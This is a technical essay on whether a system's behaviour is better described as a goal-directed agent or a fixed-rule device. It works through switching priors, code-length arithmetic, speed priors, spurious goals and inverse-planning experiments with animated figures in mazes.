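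### Devices with memory

A device with a fixed rule can also describe the robot's change of sides if the rule depends on the previous turn. The device learns one probability of turning right after a right turn and another after a left turn. The first turn takes 1 bit. After right turns, the robot turns right 29 times and left once, which takes 9.9 bits. After left turns, it turns left 29 times, which takes 4.9 bits. The total is 15.8 bits, about 5 fewer than for the device that changes its rule. In effect, the device learns that the robot nearly always repeats its previous turn.

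So whether a device has changed depends on what its rule can take into account. The general 2018 definition lets a device use the whole history of inputs and outputs, so a rule that changes at some point still counts as a device. Only the narrow class of devices used in the maze experiments excludes such rules.

Context trees form a class broader than this one but narrower than the class of all programs. A context tree specifies which recent symbols the next one depends on, and this dependence can reach further back after some symbols than after others. Context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a maximum memory. With a memory of at most one turn there are only two trees, and when each has a weight of one half, the robot's run takes 16.8 bits. The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum memory. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact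 Bayes Factors* (Paulichen and Freguglia, 2026) gives a count of about 10^217 for two symbols and a memory of ten. A recursive algorithm can still compute the average exactly.

The switching version by Veness and colleagues also lets the device move from a short memory to a longer one during the run. *Change-point Detection and Segmentation of Discrete Data using Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) goes further by giving each segment its own tree and probabilities. For systems with a finite set of actions, this model is a ready-made changing device that could replace the fixed table in an agent-versus-device test.

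### From device to agent within one run

Once both sides may change, the same mixture can cover a system that starts as a device and becomes an agent. In a changepoint mixture, the probability of each segment then becomes

B = ½ · P(segment | agent) + ½ · P(segment | device)

Either type, agent or device, may describe each new segment. Changes of goal, of rule and from one type to the other all have the same hazard, and the mixture sums over all the possibilities.

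The result is a verdict for each step. Van Erven and colleagues compute the corresponding quantity for statistical models, which is the posterior probability that a given model is in use for the next observation.

A small example has 20 steps and two types with fixed predictions. For the first ten steps, the device description gives each action a probability of 0.9 and the agent description gives it 0.3. For the last ten steps, the two probabilities swap. The type changes with probability 0.05 between steps, and the weights follow the fixed share updates. The table shows the probability of "agent". The last column also uses later actions, through the backward algorithm.

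| Step | One verdict for the run so far | Verdict for this step | Verdict for this step in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.00005 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.0005 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The single verdict ends at exactly one half, which is correct for the whole run but uninformative about any part of it. The verdict for each step favours the agent from step 13, three steps into the new behaviour. The code lengths also show a change, since either type alone needs 18.9 bits for the run, while "device for ten steps, then agent" needs 9.7 bits, including 6.7 for the prior.

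But the verdict can change even if the system doesn't. One description can overtake another because it had more probabilities to learn, as the richer model of the novel did. The maze device, for example, needs 2 bits for the first action in a new context and, if the same action always follows, less than 1 bit from the fourth visit on. Suppose a triangle runs in circles and some goal happens to give each of its moves a probability of one half, or 1 bit. The agent description then predicts better on the first two laps and the device description from the fourth lap on, so the verdict can move from agent to device while the triangle does the same thing on every lap. An observer can check for this by first learning the device's probabilities from other runs. If the verdict then no longer changes, the original change was due to learning.

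### Devices that contain agents

Giving devices more freedom eventually causes the opposite problem. In the idealised test, the device class contains every program that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. One such program combines a planner, a model of the environment and a description of a goal. It computes the best actions for the goal and predicts them with a small probability of error, as the agent hypothesis does.

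Let c be the combined length in bits of the planner and the environment model, and ℓ(u) the length of the description of goal u. The agent hypothesis for u has prior weight 2^(−ℓ(u)). The matching device program has a length of about ℓ(u) + c bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^c. The same holds for every goal, and adding up the goals gives

P(actions | device) ≥ 2^(−c) · P(actions | agent)

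The margin can therefore never exceed c bits, however long the run. Orseau and colleagues call the extra program an interpreter for agents.

Changes of goal do not remove this limit. A device program can contain a list of the steps at which the goal changes and the new goal each time. The list adds bits to the program, but the switching prior penalises the agent hypothesis for the same information, so the two penalties roughly cancel. A device can also avoid the list by combining a planner with fixed share. Fixed share is a rule that turns a history into probabilities, so the combined program is a single device. It covers every switching agent at once, and its length doesn't depend on how many changes occur.

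A short run may end before the agent's margin reaches the limit c. If the planner and the environment model take 200 bits, the odds for the agent can still reach 2^200 to one. On a long run, the margin stops growing at c, which shows that the agent description is shorter only because the idealised test does not count the planner's bits.

The argument also works in reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can infer what a person wants without knowing how rational the person is. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Any deterministic rule can be split this way trivially. The reward is 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In any reasonable programming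 language, this description is only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one.

In an agent-versus-device test, restating a rule as a goal therefore takes at most a constant number of bits more than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic rules also covers changing rules, so even "turn right 30 times, then left 30 times" is the only optimal behaviour for some unchanging goal in some environment. If the classes of agents and devices are both unrestricted, the margin for any such rule stays between two constants whose size depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a strange enough language can make such constants arbitrarily large. They conclude that observers also need assumptions about goals and rationality that they cannot get from behaviour alone.

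The limits don't count against letting the wall-follower change its rule, because they apply to classes that contain planners, and a table of reactions contains no planner even if it changes over time.

### The speed prior

To keep planners from passing as cheap devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest charging devices for computing time. A prior that does this is called a speed prior, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version that gives a program of length ℓ the weight

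2^(−ℓ) / t

where t is the number of operations it needs to produce the data. The running time thus adds log₂ t bits, which is 20 bits for a million operations and 40 for a trillion. A simple reaction runs quickly and pays little. A planner that tries out every sequence of four possible moves, H steps ahead, needs about 4^H operations and pays 2H bits. In a small maze, where planning is quick, the charge does little to raise the limit on the margin.

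This scheme does not penalise agents for planning time, so a slow rule can avoid the running-time penalty if it is encoded as a goal. Everything may then begin to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore propose lowering the prior weight of a goal, for example from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

The effect depends on which speed prior the devices get. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/t, which counts a program's length twice. The lowered goal prior has the same factor of 2. Orseau and colleagues may have taken the factor from Schmidhuber's version, but they cite both versions and don't say which one they mean.

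The table compares the options for three invented cases. The first is a 50-bit rule that runs for a million operations and takes 10 more bits to express as a goal. The other two are genuine goals of 30 and 200 bits. Describing either one as a device requires a planner and an environment model, which together take 100 bits and run for a trillion operations. All figures in the table are in bits and exclude the actions.

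| Behaviour | Device, length counted once | Device, length counted twice | Agent, usual prior | Agent, lowered prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 50 bits | 70 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Goal of 30 bits | 170 | 300 | 30 | 60 |
| Goal of 200 bits | 340 | 640 | 200 | 400 |

With the usual goal prior, the rule is wrongly classified as an agent under both speed priors. If the devices' length counts once, the lowered goal prior corrects this by a margin of 50 bits, but the system with the 200-bit goal is then classified as a device, however well it pursues that goal. If the length counts twice, that system is still classified as an agent, but the rule scores equally well as an agent and as a device, and a slower rule would still be classified as an agent.

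A natural objection is that the penalty is ad hoc. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of 2 as an example without deriving it, and there is no argument for choosing it over 1.5 or 3. It penalises long goals whether they are contrived or merely complicated. If the weight shared at each step goes to the goals in proportion to their prior weights, naming the new goal after a change also takes 2ℓ(u) bits instead of ℓ(u), so a switching agent with long goals is penalised again at every change.

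Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising agents for computing time as well, though it seems fairer, would bring the original problem back. Their planner first checks whether the reward has the form "1 for doing what this rule prescribes". If so, it runs the rule directly instead of planning. The disguised rule then takes hardly more time than the plain one, and the two descriptions are again within a constant of each other.

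None of this affects the published maze results, because those experiments used neither the speed prior nor the lowered goal prior. Filan and colleagues estimate that computing Schmidhuber's speed prior takes exponential time and computing their own takes doubly exponential time, so both are far too slow for practical use. A practical test has to restrict its device class anyway, and a class without planners avoids the interpreter problem.

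### Different rates for devices

If devices change their rules less often than agents change their goals, that would justify a lower switching rate for devices, but hardly the rate of zero used in the 2018 test. For the wall-follower, the changing device needs 20.0 bits at a constant switching rate of 0.001 and 29.8 bits at a rate of one in a million. It needs as many bits as the static device only if the rate falls to about 1 in 7 quadrillion. An observer who uses the static device in effect claims that changes are at least that rare.

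Moderate differences in rates add up if there are many changes. Each factor of ten between the agent's rate and the device's rate shifts the margin by about 3.3 bits per change. This is a modest correction for one change, but over ten changes it multiplies the odds for the agent by about 10 billion, so a guess about the rates can determine the test's result.

Evidence from outside the run could justify giving agents and devices different switching rates. If maintenance records show that robots of this model change sides once in 10,000 walls, the device rate should be 0.0001, and the robot's run takes 23.2 bits. Knowledge of the mechanism could also justify a difference, for instance if the robot has a timer that reverses its turns. The mere intuition that changeable things are more like agents does not justify one, because it builds the conclusion into the prior.

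Choosing switching rates is part of the larger problem of choosing a frame of reference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate, derived from Dennett's intentional stance, is predictive power, which would favour the switching rates that best predict other runs of similar systems. Paulichen and Freguglia similarly compare priors over context trees by the probability each prior gives to the data. The difference in code length then measures how much better one prior predicted the data.

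Without such evidence, both sides can learn their rates of change from the run, starting from the same prior over rates. Encoding the robot's single change takes 10.6 bits under Jeffreys' prior, close to the 10.8 bits under the decaying rate. Two descriptions with the same number of changes then need the same number of bits for their timing, while a description that needs fewer changes keeps its advantage. This treats agents and devices equally without requiring them to change equally often.

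## When goals switch very often

Orseau and colleagues count a system that changes its goal as an agent only if the changes are rare. Frequent switching removes the agent description's advantage, but it doesn't necessarily make the system look like a device. A device description still needs a rule that predicts the behaviour, and there may be none.

### Sharing all the weight at every step

Take the version of fixed share that spreads the shared weight over all N goals, and let it share everything at every step. Each goal then starts every step with weight 1/N, however well or badly it has predicted so far, and the mixture becomes

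P(x_t | past) = (1/N) · Σ_g P(x_t | g)

Koolen and de Rooij call this an elementwise mixture. Past actions give it no information about the current goal, because pooling all the weights erases their differences. Its advantage is that it assigns a reasonable probability to any action that is likely under at least one goal.

Suppose that from some cell in the maze the best move towards three of the balloons is up and the best move towards the fourth is left. With an error rate of 0.05, the average gives "up" a probability of 0.717, "left" 0.25 and the other two moves 0.017 each. These numbers never change, so an observer could work them out once for every cell, write them in a table and no longer need to consider the balloons. The table is a fixed rule, so it is a device in the general 2018 sense, though it isn't in the narrower device class of the maze experiments.

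A switching agent with a lower rate is also a rule of this kind, by the argument about devices that contain planners. But its predictions depend on which goal the earlier actions fitted, and this dependence disappears when all the weight is shared.

If the shared weight goes only to the other goals, the same limit is reached at α = (N − 1)/N, or 0.75 for four goals. Changing a goal then takes as many bits as keeping it, and at higher rates it takes fewer. At α = 1 the goal must change at every step. With two goals, that leaves only the sequences ABAB… and BABA…, so the system is perfectly predictable once a single bit specifies which one it follows.

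### The cost of a new goal at every step

Suppose that every goal has exactly one best action and the agent makes no errors. If k of the N goals recommend the action that the system takes, the average gives that action probability k/N, and encoding it takes

log₂ N − log₂ k

bits. The first term is the cost of naming one goal out of N. The second is a refund, because any of the k goals would have produced the same action and the mixture doesn't need to say which one it was.

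If the goals cover A possible actions evenly, each action has k = N/A goals behind it, and the cost is log₂ A bits per step. A fair die with A sides needs the same number. It makes no difference whether there are four goals or four thousand. Errors make no difference either, since an ε-greedy agent then gives each action a probability of

(1/A) · (1 − ε) + ((A − 1)/A) · ε/(A − 1) = 1/A

An observer who allows a new goal at every step, with goals in every direction, therefore has no model of the behaviour. The observer can still partly predict the behaviour where several goals favour the same move. For example, in a corridor that leads to three of the four balloons, a move along the corridor takes log₂ (4/3) = 0.42 bits to encode instead of 2.

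Between rare changes and a fresh goal at every step, the cost rises gradually. If the goal changes at a fraction α of the steps and the prior uses the same rate, naming the goals takes

α · log₂(N − 1) + H(α)

bits per step. With four goals, this comes to 0.10 bits for a change every 100 steps, 0.37 for every 20, 1.04 for every 5 and 1.79 for every 2. The maximum is log₂ N, or 2 bits, at α = 0.75.

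### The shortest segment that favours the agent

A goal has to last long enough to repay the bits that introduce it. Let g be the number of bits per step by which the device's code is longer than the agent's once the current goal is known. If every segment lasts ℓ steps and the switching rate is tuned to 1/ℓ, each segment contains one change and ℓ − 1 steps without one. Together these take

log₂(N − 1) + ℓ · H(1/ℓ)

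bits, and the agent description is shorter overall if ℓ · g is larger than this.

With four goals and a gain of 1 bit per step, a segment of five steps gains 5 bits and loses log₂ 3 + 5 · H(1/5) = 5.19 bits. A segment of six steps gains 6 bits and loses 5.49 bits. The break-even point is about 5.3 steps. The table gives the shortest whole segment that favours the agent for other gains and longer lists of goals.

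| Gain per step | 4 goals | 16 goals | 100 goals | 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 bit | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.5 bits | 14 | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| 0.25 bits | 33 | 44 | 56 | 71 |

A small gain lengthens the necessary segment more than a long list of goals does. Going from four goals to a thousand makes the segment two or three times as long, while cutting the gain from 1 bit to a quarter of a bit makes it more than four times as long. In the earlier example, where the device gave each move a probability of 0.6 and the agent erred once in 20 moves, the gain is 0.66 bits and segments of ten steps are enough.

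Near the break-even point, the verdict depends strongly on segment length. In a run of 100 steps with four goals and a gain of 1 bit, the test favours the device by 19 bits when segments last four steps and by 2 bits when they last five. It favours the agent by 40 bits when they last ten.

These figures include the bits needed to specify one particular sequence of goals, so they are slightly too strict for the full mixture. But they are calculated for a known switching rate, and learning the rate adds at most 4.3 bits over 100 steps.

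### When neither description compresses the behaviour

With four possible moves, an agent that never errs gains 2 bits per step over a die, the largest gain possible. Identifying the current goal among four takes at most 2 bits per step, so this agent does at least as well as a device that predicts no better than a die, however often it switches. An agent that errs cannot fall far behind a die either. If each step has one best action, an error rate of 3/4 gives all four moves the same probability under every goal, so the agent mixture already contains a die. With 50 equally weighted error rates, one of them almost exactly 3/4, the agent's code for 100 moves can be only about 4 nats longer than the die's.

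Frequent switching therefore leads to a clear device verdict only if some rule compresses the behaviour. Suppose a triangle moves alternately left and right for 20 steps in a corridor with a red balloon at the left end and a blue one at the right. A device that reacts to its last move learns to turn back every time and encodes the run in 7.8 bits. A single goal with a free error rate needs 21.9 bits, slightly more than the 20 bits for a fair coin. Switching goals doesn't help, because naming a new goal at every step would take 81 bits under the decaying rate of Orseau and colleagues. The device encoding is therefore about 14 bits shorter than the single-goal encoding.

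Much of the agent description's loss here comes from its decaying rate. If it instead learns the rate α, with Jeffreys' prior, its estimate soon approaches one goal change per step, and it needs at most 8.4 bits for the whole run. It then captures the same regularity as the device, so the test scores "turn back after every move" and "change your goal after every move" almost equally.

If instead the triangle draws a new balloon at random before each move, and the four balloons lie in four different directions, neither description has a pattern to use. Both need about 2 bits per step, as for random moves, so small overheads decide the verdict. Suppose each of the four moves comes up 25 times in 100 steps, and the best move towards each balloon matches the actual one 25 times. A very simple device, which learns one set of probabilities for the four moves and ignores its surroundings, needs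 143.8 nats. The static agent needs 140.9 and wins with a probability of 0.95. Neither explains the behaviour, but the agent has only its error rate to learn while the device has three probabilities, and that difference is enough to produce a confident verdict. In the published random run, which used a richer class of devices, the device won with a probability of 0.92.

If neither code is clearly shorter than the die's, the result should therefore be "neither", whatever the posterior probability. The system may still be choosing its balloons by some internal process, but its moves give no evidence of it. Looking inside the system has its own problems. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains classifiers on the internal activations of networks trained with sparse or dense loss functions. The method treats sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness, which again assumes an answer to where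 goals begin.

### Gains that come from averaging

A switching mixture can do much better than a static one without following any changes. Amer and Long (2026) give an example that doesn't involve goals in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*. They tested forecasts of how many hard drives of each model would fail in the data centres of the storage company Backblaze. They used 21 forecasting methods as experts over 34 quarters, and 31 over nine years. They combined the methods with fixed share to all experts and scored each combination by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual counts.

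The table shows the results in nats for the version with one set of weights for the whole fleet. Positive numbers mean a better score than the best single method.

| Combination | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Static mixture | −3 | −3 |
| Share of 1/T per round | 394 | 518 |
| Share of 0.25 | 415 | 522 |
| Share of 0.5 | 419 | 525 |
| Everything shared in every round | 402 | 527 |
| Always use the best method so far | −58 | −408 |
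| Best method in each round, chosen in hindsight | 491 | 556 |

Sharing everything, which discards all records of past performance, achieved 96% of the largest quarterly gain and had the best yearly score. Amer and Long conclude that nearly all the gain comes from mixing the methods rather than from updating the weights. Nine different methods led in at least one quarter, but knowing the last leader was little help in predicting the next. A forecaster who always switched to the latest leader did worse than one who used the best single method throughout.

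The small penalty for naming an expert explains why equal weights did so well. With 21 methods, an equal mixture is never more than ln 21 = 3.04 nats behind the best method of the round. Over 34 quarters this adds up to at most 104 nats, so the mixture was certain to gain at least 491 − 104 = 387 nats, and it gained 402. For the yearly forecasts, the same calculation gives a minimum of 525, and the actual gain was 527. Each round covered failures across the whole fleet, which provided so much evidence that having the best method available gained far more than 3 nats, even in a single round. Equal weights have no such advantage in the maze, where one move provides at most 2 bits, exactly the amount needed to name one of four balloons.

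Amer and Long also tried separate weights for each drive model, and equal weights again came close to the best setting, with 1,725 nats against 1,886 for the quarterly forecasts. Overconfidence probably accounts for part of this gain. The best single method's 95% ranges contained only 82% of the counts. Averaging many forecasts gives wider ranges, which contained 91%. A narrow forecast loses many nats on a surprising count, so a wider one can score better even if it doesn't identify the right method.

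Forecasters call this pattern the forecast combination puzzle. *From Many Models, One* (2025) describes it as the finding that simple averages often do better than weighted ones in practice. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) reports that, on intensive-care records from five databases, choosing the best model for each variable improved on the best single model by 3.8% on average. A blend of five models weighted only by rank improved on it by 7.2%, and a fitted combination by 8.7%. Fitting the weights helped in that case, but most of the improvement came from blending.

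The same thing can happen in an agent-versus-device test. Suppose there are two goals and two possible moves, the error rate is fixed at 0.1, and the system's moves fit each goal half the time. A single goal needs 1.74 bits per step on average, while the equal average of the two goals needs 1 bit because it gives each move a probability of one half. Someone who saw only the 0.74-bit saving might take it as evidence that the goal keeps changing, when the average merely avoids bad predictions. If the error rate is free, a single goal can also give each move a probability of about one half, and most of the saving disappears.

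A simple control is to run the equal average on the same path. On the earlier 40-step path with one change of balloon, suppose the two unused balloons always recommend the two remaining moves. The equal average then needs 80 bits, the static agent 76 and fixed share 13.3, so the gain comes from following the change. Orseau and colleagues do not report such a control for their switching run. For part of that run, the triangle was in a corridor leading to several balloons, so an equal average would also have predicted some of the moves well.

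### Free switches

The opposite error makes everything look like an agent. The observer makes it by picking the best sequence of goals after the run and counting only the bits for the actions. If every possible action is best for some goal, some sequence of goals always explains the run perfectly. A hundred random moves then take 0 bits with an error rate of zero, against about 200 bits for any complete description, and the odds favour the agent by about 10^60 to one. An observer can easily make this error by accident, for example by finding the most probable sequence of goals with the Viterbi algorithm and reporting only how well it fits the actions.

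These perfect scores are not probabilities. The procedure assigns 1 to each of the A^T possible runs of T steps with A actions, so the scores sum to A^T. Dividing by A^T gives a valid code but adds log₂ A bits per step, which makes the result equivalent to a fair die again. Unlimited switching therefore explains nothing, and it appears to explain every run only when the observer leaves out those bits.

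Economists have studied a problem similar to free switching. A person who chooses fish over steak, but steak when the menu also lists salad, can't be following a single ranking of the three dishes. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow several rankings and require only that each choice be the best under one of them. With n dishes, n rankings can explain any choices, one with each dish at the top. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask how few rankings can explain a given pattern of choices, and derive a tight upper bound on that number for arbitrary choices.

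The number of rankings is a reasonable measure of complexity, but it doesn't reflect how often the person switches between them. Two rankings that alternate irregularly over a thousand menus count the same as two rankings with a single switch. Yet the irregular pattern may take up to 1,000 bits to describe, while the single switch takes about 11.

### Goals made to fit

Even a single goal can explain any behaviour if the observer can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. In McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic rules, the environment can vary along with the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version for a fixed environment. For any policy in any environment, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal, and if the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. One such reward function penalises every action the policy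 never takes.

Encoding a random path of 40 steps takes 85.4 bits with a spurious (made-to-fit) goal of this kind, including 5.4 for the unknown error rate, but only 80 with a die. Switching can also make goals fit. If every cell of the maze is a possible goal, a triangle whose goal is always a neighbouring cell can follow any path, but if targets are spread evenly in all directions, each move still takes 2 bits, as with the die.

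Spurious goals become a problem when the behaviour is regular. The device mixture encodes the triangle that runs in circles in 26.0 bits. Suppose half of the goal prior went to 256 new goals, each rewarding the repetition of a different sequence of four moves. The right goal would take 9 bits to name, and 25 faultless moves would add 4.7. The total of 13.7 bits is 12.3 fewer than the device mixture needs, so the clearest device in the maze would be classified as an agent at odds of about 5,000 to 1. If the device class got the same 256 loops as fixed rules, the margin would return to zero. The published experiments avoided this problem because their four balloons were picked by hand. A test that searches for goals automatically would need some limit on spurious goals, and the lowered goal prior of Orseau and colleagues is one attempt at this.

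A goal that gives the same reward everywhere predicts behaviour poorly, even though it makes every action optimal. It would always win if the test checked only whether each action was optimal. But the ε-greedy rule divides the probability among all the best actions, so with four equally good moves each gets at most 1/4. This goal therefore predicts no better than a fair die, and it loses to the goal of reaching a balloon if the triangle really is heading for that balloon. The goal of avoiding one particular cell predicts hardly better. It rules out one move when the triangle is next to that cell, which saves 0.42 bits, and has no effect elsewhere.

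The trivial goal can still lead the test to classify random behaviour as an agent's. If this goal were added to the four balloon goals with a weight of one fifth, the agent mixture would encode the published random run in at most 140.2 nats, compared with the device's 141.6, and the probability of "agent" would rise from 0.08 to 0.80. This assumes that each move gets a probability of exactly 1/4. Taken literally, the formula of Orseau and colleagues also reserves a share ε for wrong moves, although no move is wrong under the trivial goal, and the probability of "agent" then stays near 0.10. Including a device that picks moves uniformly at random in the device class would prevent such verdicts.

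The trivial goal, "nothing matters", can be useful for a switching agent because it describes a stretch of aimless wandering. Suppose a triangle makes 20 faultless moves towards a balloon and then 20 random ones, five of which happen to lead towards it. Describing the moves with a single goal takes 46 nats. Switching from the balloon to the trivial goal reduces this to about 38, because the random moves no longer raise the error rate for the purposeful ones.

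### Goals or bad planning

Behaviour that seems to reflect constantly changing goals could also come from one fixed goal and a planner that pursues it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the planner is unknown, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and follow the observed rule. They also show that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right combination of planner and reward. A planner that follows the rule regardless, paired with a reward of zero, is equivalent to a device, and its description is nearly as short as the shortest possible one. The description is also nearly as short for a planner that always picks the worst action, paired with a reward for breaking the rule. More generally, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very few bits to the description, so a simplicity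 prior can't be used to distinguish a system's goal from its opposite.

The 2018 test avoids most of this by allowing only ε-greedy planners, but averaging over error rates from 0 to 1 still includes the reversed planner. With two possible actions, an agent that wants the red balloon and always errs behaves like one that wants the blue balloon and never errs. For the robot that turned right at 30 walls and left at 30 more, the two goals would therefore keep equal posterior weight throughout, and the test could not distinguish a change of goal from a change of error rate. Limiting ε to below one half removes the ambiguity and can shorten the agent's code by at most 1 bit.

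That limit is an assumption about how competent agents are, and we cannot confirm it from the robot's turns. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and think people share them when judging one another's motives.

A less secure part of their case is the conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the reasonable description of a person, with real preferences and real biases, is more complex than the degenerate ones. The reasonable description could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. This seems quite likely for a triangle that a program steers towards a balloon, since the program may be little more than a planner and a target. Even then, the ambiguity between a goal and its opposite would remain.

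## Goal changes and subgoals in maze experiments

If a system suddenly changes direction, it may be pursuing one goal badly, it may have changed its goal, or it may have meant all along to stop somewhere on the way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested which of these explanations best matches people's judgments. In their example, a woman walks down a street, then turns and runs back. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand.

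### Four models of the goal

The participants watched a small circle move through a grid with walls. At each step the circle could stay where it was or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Baker and colleagues compared four models of its behaviour, all of them agent hypotheses with the same rule for errors:

P(a | goal) ∝ e^(β · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is minus the expected length of the route to the goal if the circle begins with move a, and a pause counts as a step of length 1. The constant β determines how reliably the circle picks the best move. This rule makes a move less likely the longer the detour it causes, unlike an ε-greedy rule, which makes all wrong moves equally likely. Each unit of distance beyond the best move's route adds β nats to the code length, so a detour of two squares adds 4 nats if β is 2 and 1 nat if β is 0.5.

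The models differ in what they allow as a goal. M1 is the static agent, which has one goal for the whole path. In M2, the goal is redrawn at each step with probability γ, and every goal on the list is equally likely, including the current one. This is fixed share to all goals at a constant rate, so γ is higher than the rate of real changes, as Baker (2012) notes in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

M3 has a fixed goal that may include subgoals, which are squares the circle must visit before heading for its final goal. The model adds a subgoal with probability κ and picks it at random from the whole grid. It could add several, but Baker and colleagues allowed at most one in their experiments. H is M2 with γ = 1, a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move and picks the goal that move points to.

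### Three tasks

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched 99 short animations of a circle moving on a grid of 17 by 9 squares. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, and goal C was in one of four other places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some versions it had a gap in the middle. Each animation stopped before the circle reached a goal. The participants then chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

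In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path with an earlier point marked on it, and rated which goal the circle had in mind at that point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched complete paths to a single marked goal and predicted how the same circle would get there from a new starting square.

To compare the models with people, Baker and colleagues fitted each model's parameters to a random part of the ratings and measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the table shows the average correlations.

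| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Prediction of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, goal with subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M2 did only slightly better than H in the first experiment, because on most paths the latest move already points to the right goal. The two models differ on a few paths where the wall has a gap. A circle that goes over the top of the wall does not take the shorter route to B through the gap, which suggests that it is heading for A. By the tenth move, its latest moves fit A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while H gave the two almost the same rating. On some of these paths, the eleventh move went towards B. People then rated B more likely, as did M2 and H, but M1 still favoured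 A. Only M2 matched people's judgments at both points.

For judgments made in hindsight, M1 and M3 must give the same answer for every marked point on a path, because they assume that the goal never changed. People's answers varied along the path, and M2 can follow this variation by combining the forward recursion with a backward pass through the later moves.

### The switching rate in people's judgments

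The γ that best matched people's judgments was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. With three goals, these values correspond to actual switching rates α of 0.17 and 0.43, and to penalties of 3.3 and 1.4 bits per switch.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the hindsight task itself may have made people think of changing goals. The higher rate can't mean that the circle changed its goal more often, because both experiments used the same set of paths. The best β also fell, from 2.0 to 0.5, so people seem to have expected more errors. This may be partly because the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the figures decided where to go, and judging in hindsight may also have been harder.

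The circle's goal never changed, because the experimenters built every path by choosing one destination and a route around the wall or through the gap. A rate of 0.17 would imply about two changes in 13 moves. The fitted rate therefore measures how quickly people discount earlier moves, not how often the goal changes.

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report on the first two experiments, gives correlations for several fixed rates of goal change. It counts only real changes, so its rate is α. The table shows the correlation at the best β for each rate.

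| Switching rate α | Switch cost in bits | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The judgments made during the path barely constrain the rate, since rates from 0.10 to 0.67 fit them about equally well. The judgments in hindsight rule out the lowest rate more clearly. An observer who takes α for an agent-versus-device test from human judgments must therefore choose which task to use. Between the two best-fitting rates, the agent's code length differs by almost 2 bits for every change of goal.

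### How well the models describe the paths

A correlation with people's ratings is not a code length, so it cannot be used to calculate the margin. Baker and colleagues also calculated the probability of the paths themselves under each model, averaged over all goals and all values of β, γ and κ. M2 therefore gets no advantage from a γ chosen to fit the paths. The table shows the logarithms of these probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, removing the minus sign gives the code length in nats.

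| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | −773.6 | −1,118.5 | −457.2 |
| M2, changing goal | −641.9 | −832.4 | −294.3 |
| M3, goal with subgoals | −651.6 | −860.1 | −236.5 |
| H, latest move only | −778.5 | −1,068.1 | −391.5 |

In the first experiment, occasional switching shortens the code by 131.7 nats compared with one fixed goal. Unlimited switching lengthens it by 4.9 nats, because the model no longer uses earlier moves to infer the current goal. In the second experiment, unlimited switching shortens the code by 50.4 nats compared with a fixed goal. This is probably because people saw only the longest version of each path, and many of the turns that fit a single goal poorly come late.

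Baker and colleagues note that in each experiment the model that best describes the paths also best matches people's judgments. The two rankings agree only on the best model. In the first experiment, H was the second-best match to people's judgments but described the paths worst. The latest move is often enough to guess the goal, but a model that guesses the goal well can still predict the next move badly.

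The size of these differences should be interpreted cautiously because many of the shorter animations in the first experiment are the opening parts of longer ones, so the total counts the same moves several times. This is reasonable if each animation shows a different figure, as the experimenters told participants in their cover story, but it exaggerates how much evidence the distinct moves provide.

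### Paths through the same point

The third experiment had eight conditions, each with four example paths to the marked goal. In half of the conditions, the paths bent to pass through one square although a shorter route was available, which gave people a reason to infer that the square was a subgoal. In the other half, the paths were direct. After each example, participants rated whether the circle would take a direct route from a new starting square or a longer one through the possible subgoal.

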